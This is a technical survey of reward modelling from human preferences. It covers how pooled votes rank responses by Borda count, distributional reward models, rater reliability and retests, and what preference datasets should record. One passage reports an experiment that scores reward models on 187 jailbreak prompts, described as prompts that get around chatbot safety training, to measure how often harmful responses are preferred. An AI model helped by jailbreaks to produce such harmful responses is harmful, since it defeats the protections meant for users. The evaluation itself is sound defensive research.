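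A developer with a fixed budget must choose between recruiting more raters and collecting more comparisons from each. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on the whole population can exceed its error on the training data. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater, because new raters reveal more about the population than further answers from the same ones. Yet a single comparison from each person gives almost no information about that person's weights, and none about whether they would choose the same way again. A mixed design limits both problems by having many people judge a few pairs each and a smaller group judge several dozen each.

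## Hidden differences between raters: what the pooled reward optimises

Most developers pool all raters' comparisons and train a single reward model on them, without data on which rater made each comparison. The loss function determines how that model combines conflicting preferences, whether or not the developer has thought about it.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater received and a momentary lapse of attention. The definition therefore covers both stable personal preferences and rating errors.

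The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps pupils apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on everyone's votes, it learns to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but some low-income students will not find out how they could afford college.

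The utility u(a, z) is how much a rater in context z values response a. The reward model has access only to the vote share P(a ≻ b), which is the share of contexts in which a has higher utility than b. The average utility of a is the mean of u(a, z) over all contexts.

### Pooled comparisons rank responses by Borda count

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating another response. It takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. With n candidate responses,

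$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks responses in this order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

The argument is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any score makes no difference, which gives one equation for each response:

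$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a when a meets every other response once, and the right side is the actual number. Adding one half to both sides, for an imaginary contest between a and itself, makes the left side a sum over all n responses. This sum is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

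*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Zermelo, and later Bradley and Terry, assumed that the results followed a single scale of strength. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it also applies when people want different things.

Training on majority labels instead makes the model rank responses by how many others they beat in a head-to-head vote, however narrowly. This is known as the Copeland rule.

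Real reward models are more constrained than the theorem assumes, because one network has to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

### When votes and average utility agree

A vote records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across individual rankings, whereas its average utility also depends on how much more each person values one response than another.

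The two orders are the same if the hidden part of utility, the difference between u(a, z) and its average, has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. A technical condition also rules out some distributions with gaps. Both pools of raters in the section on reliability meet these requirements, because preferences and errors had the same spread for every response. For both pools, pooled votes and mean ratings would rank responses by shared quality, whether raters disagreed because of taste or carelessness. The orders can differ when people are more divided about some responses than about others, or when a minority cares much more than the majority.

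Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 point, and 40% prefer B to A by 10 points. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. But the average difference in utility is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$$

so B is better by 3.4 points on average. Regression on ratings converges to average utility and would choose B. A five-point scale would limit the 10-point gap to 4, but B would still lead by 1.0.

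Mean ratings preserve how strongly raters prefer one response to another, which votes discard, provided that a point on the scale means the same to every rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Neither method records who holds which view. B would also have an average lead of 3.4 points if everyone preferred it by 3.4 points, and in that case choosing B would disappoint nobody.

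No algorithm can recover average utility from votes alone. Suppose half of one population values B 3 points above A and the other half values it 1 point below, so B is better by 1 point on average. In a second population, half value B 1 point above A and half value it 3 points below, so B is worse by 1 point on average. The vote is split evenly in both populations, so any method that uses only votes must give the same answer for both.

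Pooled votes can also produce the wrong ranking when the majority favours the better response. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option *a* has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, *b* has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and *c* has a utility of 2 for everyone. Option *a* has the highest average utility and wins 60% of the votes against either alternative. But *b* wins 90% of the votes against *c*, which raises its Borda count to 65%, compared with 60% for *a*. The pooled reward model therefore scores *b* highest. Majority labels would have ranked *a* first, although they discard more information.

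### Careless votes contain some strength of preference

The calculation for A and B changes if people make mistakes. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. Someone who prefers A by 1 point then picks it 73% of the time, while someone who prefers B by 10 points almost always picks B. Response A gets 0.6 × 73%, or 44% of the votes, so the pooled reward model correctly scores B higher.

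People who care less make more mistakes in this model, so the error rate reflects how strong their preferences are. If people with a 1-point preference for A made fewer mistakes and picked it 90% of the time, A would get 54% of the votes and win. So making raters more careful can make a pooled reward model worse at finding the response with the highest average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility can be lost by training on the pooled reward, which they describe as the utility function of a "mythical" user. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained language model. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more often people choose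 the option with higher utility for them.

If each person supplies one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about η/2 for some population. The worst-case distortion of a pooled reward is at least about η when η is large, and at most a multiple of η². When η is 10, people choose the better of two responses 73% of the time if the responses differ by 0.1 in utility. In the worst case, any method then reaches at most about a fifth of the achievable average utility, and a pooled reward at most about a tenth.

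These figures apply when there is no limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point. RLHF limits that movement, and the worst case for a pooled reward can then grow exponentially with η.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback stays at about η/2 with or without the limit. It trains a language model whose responses win at least half of the votes against any other model's, rather than giving each response a single score. It still uses only votes, so if 60% of people consistently vote for A, it also chooses A.

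All these bounds describe the least favourable population that the mathematics allows. They don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

### From a 60% vote to 98% of responses

Reinforcement learning can turn a narrow lead into near-certainty. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to write A or B. The policy that maximises the objective in the first section then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

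where β is the penalty weight in that objective. After a 60% vote, the score difference is 0.41. With a β of 1, the model writes A 60% of the time, in proportion to the votes. With a β of 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time. The people who prefer B make up 40% of the population but get their preferred response 2% of the time. Rejection sampling goes further, because it keeps A whenever both responses are among the candidates.

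Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse. It happens even if the reward model has learned the vote share perfectly, so a soft label alone does not protect a minority.

### A response that is nobody's favourite

The first section compared a response that three raters score 5 and two score 1 with one that all five score 4. If we add a third response that appeals only to the two raters who give the first a 1, the raters form two opposed groups, and the response that all five score 4 is a compromise between them.

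| Response | Score from three raters | Score from two raters | Mean rating | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 40% |

Response B has the highest mean, although nobody ranks it first. A model trained on the mean ratings would choose B, and one trained on pooled votes would choose A.

The argument for B is good if the ratings mean the same to everyone. Moving from A to B lowers the rating by 1 point for three people and raises it by 3 points for the other two. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to should expect 3.4 points from A and 4 from B. A coin toss between the two groups' favourites would give each person an average of 3 points, so all five raters would prefer B to the coin toss.

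The argument depends on the chatbot having to give everyone the same response. If it can find out who is asking, it can give each person a response they score 5, one point higher than they score B. A developer who has kept only the mean scores cannot tell that this is possible.

Voting theorists usually describe Borda count as favouring compromises, and Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. In the table it favours A, but this depends on which other responses are in the comparison. If we add a response D, which is B with a spelling mistake, everyone ranks it just below B. Because B beats D every time, B's Borda count rises to 67% and overtakes A's, which stays at 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

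Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so this sensitivity to near-copies matters in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The correction makes the learned scores stable, but it requires choosing a way to measure closeness.

Borda count also rewards dishonest votes. If the three raters who like A pretended to prefer D to B, B would fall to 47% and A would win again. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but users who care how a chatbot handles a political question might have more.

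Votes and averages both hide some differences between responses. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The two tie on votes and average utility, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off would choose the first. The researchers report that one comparison per person cannot support such a choice, while two can be enough to recover the distribution of preferences, under some assumptions about its form.

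### The first distributional reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a distribution of utilities for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and later models covered in the section on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 build on it. The other version is categorical and predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utilities. To find the chance that response A beats response B, it compares every possible utility of A with every possible utility of B and counts ties as half a win. Both versions learn from ordinary votes without rater identifiers.

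To measure how much hidden context matters in a dataset, they calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the predicted means}}{\text{variance of the predicted means} + \text{average predicted variance}}$$

A low value means that much of the variation in utility comes from something the model doesn't receive as input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. If a developer combines the two kinds of comparison, the criterion becomes hidden context. But in the original data, the harmlessness comparisons mostly came with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could predict the criterion from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion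 as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

They then fine-tuned reward models from Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with human raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

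| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
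| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, a pessimistic estimate of utility. A harmful answer to a jailbreak scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its predicted distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low. When they ranked responses by the mean instead, both distributional models chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did.

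The models' r² also revealed the mixture of criteria. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The two versions' values differ so much on the same data that a single r² means little, but r² fell in both when the criteria were mixed.

The experiment used partly machine-written labels and shows that a reward model can detect a conflict its developers created between two known criteria. It doesn't show that the predicted variance measures differences between people's preferences, because careless raters would also lower r². Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

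Pessimistic ranking is sensible for jailbreaks, where one bad outcome outweighs some lost helpfulness, but it is a poor general rule for tastes. If responses are ranked by their lowest score, one that all five raters score 2 ranks above one with scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. If the two low scores were misclicks, the rule would reject an excellent response because of errors whose effect averaging would have reduced.

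Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, ran the same test with a set of reward models instead of one distribution. Their method, POPL, starts with many candidate reward models. It shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one at a time, dropping the candidates that get each one wrong unless all of them do. The survivor of each shuffle satisfies a different group of compatible comparisons. POPL then makes random changes to the survivors and repeats the process.

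When responses were ranked by their average score across the set, POPL chose the harmful response 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the 10th percentile instead reduced POPL's rate to 15.0%. The older categorical model's rate was slightly lower, at 13.4%, but the difference was only three prompts out of 187.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also point out that a model that predicts a separate distribution for each response can't show whether the same people are dissatisfied each time. Suppose half of the users dislike a chatbot's answer to one question, and half dislike its answer to another. The same half could dislike both answers, or each half could dislike one. The predicted distributions are identical in both cases, because the model doesn't connect one person's judgments across responses. A set of complete reward models can represent the difference.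 The difference hardly matters for a single answer, but over thousands of answers it determines whether the same people always get the ones they dislike.

### PACE: predicting the gain from mild optimisation

A developer with a pooled reward may want to know how much human ratings will improve if they optimise the language model slightly for it. In October 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee published a method for predicting this, called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*.

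1. Collect a set of responses, each with a score r from the reward model and a human rating H, which is the mean of several people's ratings.
2. Multiply each response's probability by e^(tr) and rescale, so that high-scoring responses become more common. This is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1/t.
3. Measure how far the new distribution has moved from the original one by the KL divergence, d.
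4. Predict the average gain in H for small d as

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

If Z is the score in standard deviations from its mean, the coefficients are

$$A = \sqrt{2}\,\text{Cov}(H, Z), \qquad B = \text{Cov}(H, Z^2) - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{Cov}(H, Z)\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

The square root appears because raising the average score by s standard deviations requires a distance of about s²/2. The coefficient A measures how closely human ratings follow the score. B describes how the gain curves as high-scoring responses become more common, and includes a correction for skewed scores. A negative B means the gain starts to level off.

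Two sets of expert ratings from SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries, show why reliability alone cannot predict the gain. In each set, the score is one expert's rating and H is the mean of the other two experts' ratings.

| | Consistency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one expert | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| A | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| B | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Predicted gain at d = 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Predicted gain at d = 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
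| Average gain on held-out summaries at d = 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The experts agreed much more on consistency, yet optimising for it produced a smaller gain at the larger distance. The average consistency score was already 4.66 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Across all SummEval ratings, the average gain at a distance of 0.10 was 0.215 points, and the average prediction error was 0.017. With A alone, the error was 0.031.

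The main tests stop at a distance of 0.10, which is very mild optimisation, since choosing the better-scoring of two responses normally moves the distribution by 0.19. In tests on SummEval that went up to 0.20, the formula still predicted the gain better than A alone. In another experiment, which used a second reward model in place of human raters, a small language model trained on preference pairs achieved about half the gain that the ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same distance.

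### More raters raise A but not necessarily B

Choi and colleagues also calculate what happens when the score is itself a mean of k ratings, each equal to H plus an independent error. Their formula for A can be rewritten with the composite reliability ρₖ:

$$A_k = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_H\sqrt{\rho_k}$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the noise ceiling from the section on reliability. If H has variance 1 and a single rater has reliability 0.25, A is 0.71 with one rater, 1.12 with five and 1.32 with twenty.

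The other coefficient, B, may not improve. Suppose most responses are good and a few are terrible, so that H has a skewness of −1, while the errors are symmetrical. Going from one rater to five then lowers B from −0.21 to −0.36, so the gain levels off sooner. At a distance of 0.10, the predicted gain is still higher with five raters (0.32) than with one (0.20).

These are gains in H, which is a human average. Stable preferences that differ independently from rater to rater count as error in this formula, as they do in composite reliability.

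The average can also hide a loss to one group. If optimisation raises the ratings of 80% of people by 0.5 points and lowers those of the other 20% by 1 point, H rises by 0.2 points. PACE could predict that gain perfectly and still not show that a fifth of the people are worse off.

The formulas for A and B are linear in H, so each coefficient for the whole population is the weighted average of that coefficient across its groups. If a developer knows which raters belong to the dissenting fifth and has enough of their ratings on the same responses, the developer could replace H with that group's mean and predict the group's loss before training begins.

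## How to measure the loss and what a preference dataset should keep

Averaging removes stable preferences and rating errors together, but a developer can measure them separately by asking some raters to judge the same responses again. Researchers seldom do this, and one interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) did not know of any case where it had been done. The paper cites a survey of the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, which found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers report a retest.

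### Separating preference from error

A developer can adapt the method that Hönekopp used for faces, with several raters per response and a small random set of repeats.

1. Assign responses to raters at random, with two or more raters for at least some of the responses.
2. Choose some of those ratings at random and have the same people repeat them some days later, without seeing their first scores.
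3. Subtract each rater's average for the session from that rater's scores. This removes leniency.
4. For every two people who rated the same response, multiply their adjusted scores, and average the products. This covariance estimates the variance of shared quality.
5. Do the same for each person's two scores for the same response. This covariance estimates the variance of shared quality plus stable preference.
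6. Average the squares of all the adjusted scores to get the total variance.

Suppose the covariance between raters is 1.0, the covariance between one rater's two occasions is 3.4, and the total variance is 4.0, as in pool B from the section on reliability. Then

$$\sigma_q^2 = 1.0, \qquad \sigma_p^2 = 3.4 - 1.0 = 2.4, \qquad \sigma_e^2 = 4.0 - 3.4 = 0.6$$

Raters' disagreement has a variance of 3.0, and 80% of it is stable preference, which averaging discards.

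*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* shows that collecting repeats can take little extra work. Each of its eight annotators rated 33 or 34 pairs of responses, then rated three of those pairs again with the two responses swapped. After the swap, an annotator who always picks the response on the left contradicts themselves, so the habit counts as error instead of preference. But some repeats came only 12 items after the originals, so annotators may have remembered their scores, and there were only 24 repeats for each question. In the example above, 24 repeats would give the 3.4 a standard error of about 1.1, while 300 would reduce it to 0.3.

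The items scored a second time should be a random sample. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. This can't happen under the model above, because one person's two scores have in common everything that two people's scores do. However, the 250 texts included groups selected for moderate or large differences between the first scores, which favors texts where the errors in those scores were unusually large. The annotators may also have come to understand the task in the same way between the two rounds.

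Harvey and colleagues note that there is no agreed interval between the first and second ratings. According to Revelle and Condon, measuring people on three or more occasions makes it possible to separate a lasting trait from a passing state. If a person's scores correlate at 0.85 after an hour and at 0.70 after both a week and a month, 0.15 of the first correlation probably came from mood or memory. In the example, stable preference would fall from 2.4 to 1.8.

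### Tasks and instructions as sources of disagreement

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s, extends this calculation to any number of sources of variance. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes its two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each source contributes, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs. Song and colleagues treated writing tasks and raters as separate sources, so they could ask whether adding a task or adding a rater would improve an exam's reliability more.

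In a preference dataset, the wording of the instructions can be one of the sources. Suppose some raters judge the same responses under two versions of the instructions, with the following covariances.

| | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| One rater on two occasions | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The top row shows that 0.3 of the apparent shared quality depends on the wording. Stable preference is 3.4 − 1.0 = 2.4 with the same wording but only 2.7 − 0.7 = 2.0 across wordings, so the other 0.4 comes from how individual raters interpret a particular version. Ordinary retests count that 0.4 as preference. If k raters each judge a response under m versions, the reliability of their mean is

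$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_{qv}^2/m + \sigma_p^2/k + (\sigma_{pv}^2 + \sigma_e^2)/(km)}$$

where the subscript v marks the parts that change with the wording. With 20 raters and one version, reliability is 0.61. Hiring more raters can't raise it above 0.70, because only m reduces the 0.3. Having the same 20 people rate under two versions raises it to 0.72.

Kinds of task need separate estimates too, since stable preference may be large for poems and close to zero for arithmetic.

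A study can separate two sources of variation only if its design varies one while holding the other fixed. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 essay scores, one for each combination of student, task and two parts of the scoring software. With only one score per combination, it has to treat the four-way interaction as error. Preference datasets in which nobody rates a response twice have the same problem.

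The theory also shows when collecting more items doesn't help. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate how well eight language models summarised 290 sentences in emojis. A conventional test found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. But the annotators had different favourites, and when Sadab and Sakhawat treated them as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. For example, one annotator's ratings rose strongly with the number of emojis, while another's did not. Such a taste affects an annotator's ratings of every sentence, so adding sentences doesn't average it out.

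Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking of the models would take 27 annotators, and that three would never be enough, however many sentences they rated. Even 27 may be too few, because the models' average ratings differed less than we would expect from the annotators' conflicting favourites alone. The usual estimate of the real variance between models is therefore zero.

### How to spend 30,000 ratings

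Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 ratings from pool B. The reward model is linear in a fixed set of features, and those features miss half of the variance in shared quality. With k raters for each of n responses, the variance of the learned weights is proportional to

$$\frac{0.5 + 3/k}{n} = \frac{0.5k + 3}{30{,}000}$$

so one rater per response is best for training. If the features captured all of shared quality, the 0.5 would vanish and k would make no difference. But with one rater per response, the developer can't measure disagreement at all.

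| Plan | Responses | Variance of the learned weights, relative to the first plan | Measures shared quality | Separates preference from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater each | 30,000 | 1.00 | no | no |
| Three raters each | 10,000 | 1.29 | yes | no |
| Five raters each | 6,000 | 1.57 | yes | no |
| Mixed, with repeats | 21,000 | 1.20 | yes | yes |

In the mixed plan, one person rates each of 18,000 responses. Three people rate each of another 3,000 responses, and one of the three rates it again. If training counts responses with more raters more heavily, this plan produces more accurate weights than having three raters for every response. It also gives an estimate of 2.4 for stable preference, with a standard error of about 0.1 overall and about 0.35 for each of ten kinds of task. A developer who needs only the overall estimate could collect 300 repeat ratings and use the other 2,700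 ratings on new responses.

In experiments with emotion labels, spreading a fixed number of labels evenly over items also did better than concentrating them on fewer items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports this result in all 15 of its simulated settings. On one dataset, the first additional label for an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the second by 0.22.

Test data are different because a developer comparing two models needs to know whether the result would hold with other raters. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), such comparisons need more raters once the analysis accounts for the same people rating many items. On one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

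The number of people also matters for training. If 40% of the population prefers short answers, the share among 30 raters will typically be off by 9 percentage points, even if each rater supplies 1,000 ratings. With 300 raters who supply 100 ratings each, the typical error is 3 points, and each person's ratings are still enough to test whether their tastes carry over from one response to another.

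### What existing data can show without repeats

Datasets without repeats can still set limits on stable preference. If several people rated each response, the upper limit is the total variance minus the covariance between raters, which is 3.0 in the example.

If the dataset also has rater codes, predicting each person's held-out ratings from their other ratings gives a lower limit on the variance due to stable preference. Suppose a pooled model explains 20% of the variance in held-out ratings and a model fitted to each rater explains 32%. The total variance is 4.0, so the additional 12% is 0.48. Stable preference therefore accounts for between 0.48 and 3.0 of the variance, a wide range that includes the true value of 2.4.

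The gap between Higashi's predictions for artworks and the retests of paintings suggests that the true value can be far above the lower limit. If a personal model brings no improvement, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit doesn't change.

The two models must learn from the same ratings, or the personal model could score higher just because it learned more about shared quality. A good check is to predict each person's choices with weights fitted to someone else, as Eldagla and colleagues did. Holding out whole sessions also keeps a passing mood from counting as taste. Even then, the lower limit includes predictable habits and misunderstandings as well as preferences.

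### Which records to keep

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every individual vote or rating, including rejected ones | Calculating vote shares and the spread of ratings, measuring agreement before filtering, and combining the ratings differently later |
| A persistent anonymous code for each rater | Removing leniency, testing whether tastes carry over, and fitting models to raters |
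| Strength of preference | Estimating how much people gain or lose, and giving weak preferences less weight |
| Repeated judgments, marked as repeats | Separating stable preference from error |
| Order of the responses, time and batch | Detecting position habits, fatigue and differences between groups of raters |
| Version of the instructions | Separating changes in wording from changes in taste |

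Strength of preference can also show which choices a rater is likely to make again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer much better, because people often did not repeat their choice when they had called the preference slight.

Batches matter when separate groups of people rate separate sets of items, since a difference between the groups can then look like a difference between the items. *Who and What?* (2026) finds no batch identifiers in any of the datasets it assesses and warns that researchers can't always reconstruct them.

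Most of these records cost almost nothing to keep, because the annotation software already has them. Additional raters and repeats cost more, and the repeats in the plans above take 1% to 10% of the budget. *Who and What?* cautions that requiring many labels per item could shut out research groups with little funding. It suggests that such groups analyse existing datasets, which is another reason to publish individual votes.

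Privacy is a more serious objection to rater codes. One vote reveals little about a person, but a hundred linked votes on politics, religion and health can amount to a profile, and raters who also wrote the prompts may have revealed their identity in them. A developer can reduce the risk by using new random codes for each dataset, destroying the list that connects codes to names, and storing the minutes since a session began instead of the date and time. For sensitive topics, it may be best to publish only vote shares and variance estimates, and share the linked votes with researchers under an agreement. Outsiders then can't fit models to individual raters, but they can still see how much of the disagreement was stable.

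### When a mean is enough

A mean rating is enough if retests find little stable preference. It can also be enough when tastes differ, if everyone has to receive the same response and the developer wants the highest average rating. Those differences then affect how satisfied people are, but not which response has the highest average.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly splits its human judgments into random halves and estimates from each half which placements people prefer. The reliability of these estimates is 0.975 when the advertisement is labeled and 0.966 when it isn't. A company that has to choose one placement for all its users can rely on such an average, although the figures don't show that individual users agree with one another.

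### When to train on vote shares

If the data are choices between responses, vote shares are usually a better target than majority labels. They require no extra labeling once several people have voted, they don't inflate the scores, and they can be used without rater codes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models that judge other models' answers to predict what share of people would prefer response B. One of their methods needs only a single vote per pair. If the model states a share s, the reward is 1 − (s − y)², where y is 1 for a vote for B and 0 otherwise. If the true share is v, the average reward is

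$$1 - (s - v)^2 - v(1 - v)$$

The last term doesn't depend on s, so the reward is highest when the model states the true share.

Before this training, the probabilities that Google's Gemma 2 9B assigned to its two possible verdicts had a mean squared error of 0.116 against ten-vote shares. Training reduced the error to 0.076. Rescaling the original probabilities with one fitted number reduced it to 0.084, so most of the gain came from correcting the model's confidence. Training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each also beat training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. This is consistent with the case for spreading the same number of votes over more pairs, but Li and colleagues used a different training method for each dataset, which may explain the difference.

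The votes in these experiments came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing invented people. In a test on human labels, the trained model agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Agreement with the majority doesn't show whether the model's probabilities match how people's votes split.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) also used simulated votes in *Beyond the Binary*. They consider several human votes per pair the gold standard but too expensive to add to existing datasets, so they had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each pair. Their loss requires a wider gap between the two scores when the votes are more lopsided. On prompts with several acceptable answers, this raised the reward model's correlation with human estimates of the vote share from 0.57 to 0.63. However, when the vote is evenly split, their loss becomes the ordinary loss on one person's choice,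 which keeps pushing the two scores apart. The vote-share loss would instead bring them together.

A single score can predict a 60–40 split, but a chatbot that optimises it may still give nearly everyone the majority's choice. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and three co-authors propose training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it:

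$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbb{1}\left[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\right] = P(A \succ B)$$

For a 60–40 split, reward models with a total weight of 0.6 would score A higher, and the rest would score B higher. A developer can train a separate language model with each reward model. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a language model, or pick a language model at random according to the weights.

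Halpern and co-authors prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard, but that a small set can come close. They build the set one model at a time, training the first on the vote shares and the next on the difference between those shares and the first model's predictions, then adjusting all the weights. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, sets of two to four reward models were better calibrated than any single reward model that always sides with one response could be.

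That baseline is easy to beat. For a 60–40 split, a model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.16, but a single Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares could predict 60% and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several reward models predict vote shares better than one. Their advantage is that each can guide a different chatbot.

The reward models in the set don't necessarily represent real groups of people either. Infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same vote shares, and without rater codes nobody can tell which mixture is correct.

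### When to predict a distribution or model raters

A reward model should predict a distribution of ratings if the developer would treat a divisive response differently from a mediocre one, for example by having the chatbot ask what the user wants. For each kind of task, repeat ratings by the same person show roughly what share of the predicted spread comes from stable preferences, which makes the spread easier to interpret.

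Fitting a model to each rater makes sense only if retests find substantial stable preferences, a person's earlier choices help predict later ones, the product can give different users different answers, and the developer has enough judgments from each user. If retests find stable preferences that the model can't predict, better features or more judgments per person may help. Until then, a distribution is the safer target.

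### When to rewrite the instructions

Sometimes the problem lies in the annotation rather than the training target. Harvey and colleagues draw on 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of these problems, which call for different remedies.

| Source | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Training, feedback or removing annotators |
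| Ambiguity | The instructions leave the answer open | Better instructions |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the necessary information | Repairing or dropping the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values or opinions | Better instructions or categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as an AI standing in for people | Removing those annotators |

Choosing the wrong remedy can also harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of many annotators and declined to pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, new annotators would have the same difficulty.

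The table of covariances above can help a developer recognise ambiguous instructions. If raters repeat their scores under the same wording but change them when the wording changes, the instructions need work. This test misses raters who misread both versions in the same way, so interviews are still useful.

The table's remedy for subjectivity, better instructions, is risky for preference data. It is appropriate if the developer wanted raters to judge accuracy and they were scoring tone. But if the developer wanted to know what people like, stricter instructions can remove the preferences the dataset was meant to record, as the tie-breaking rule in HelpSteer2-Preference may have done.
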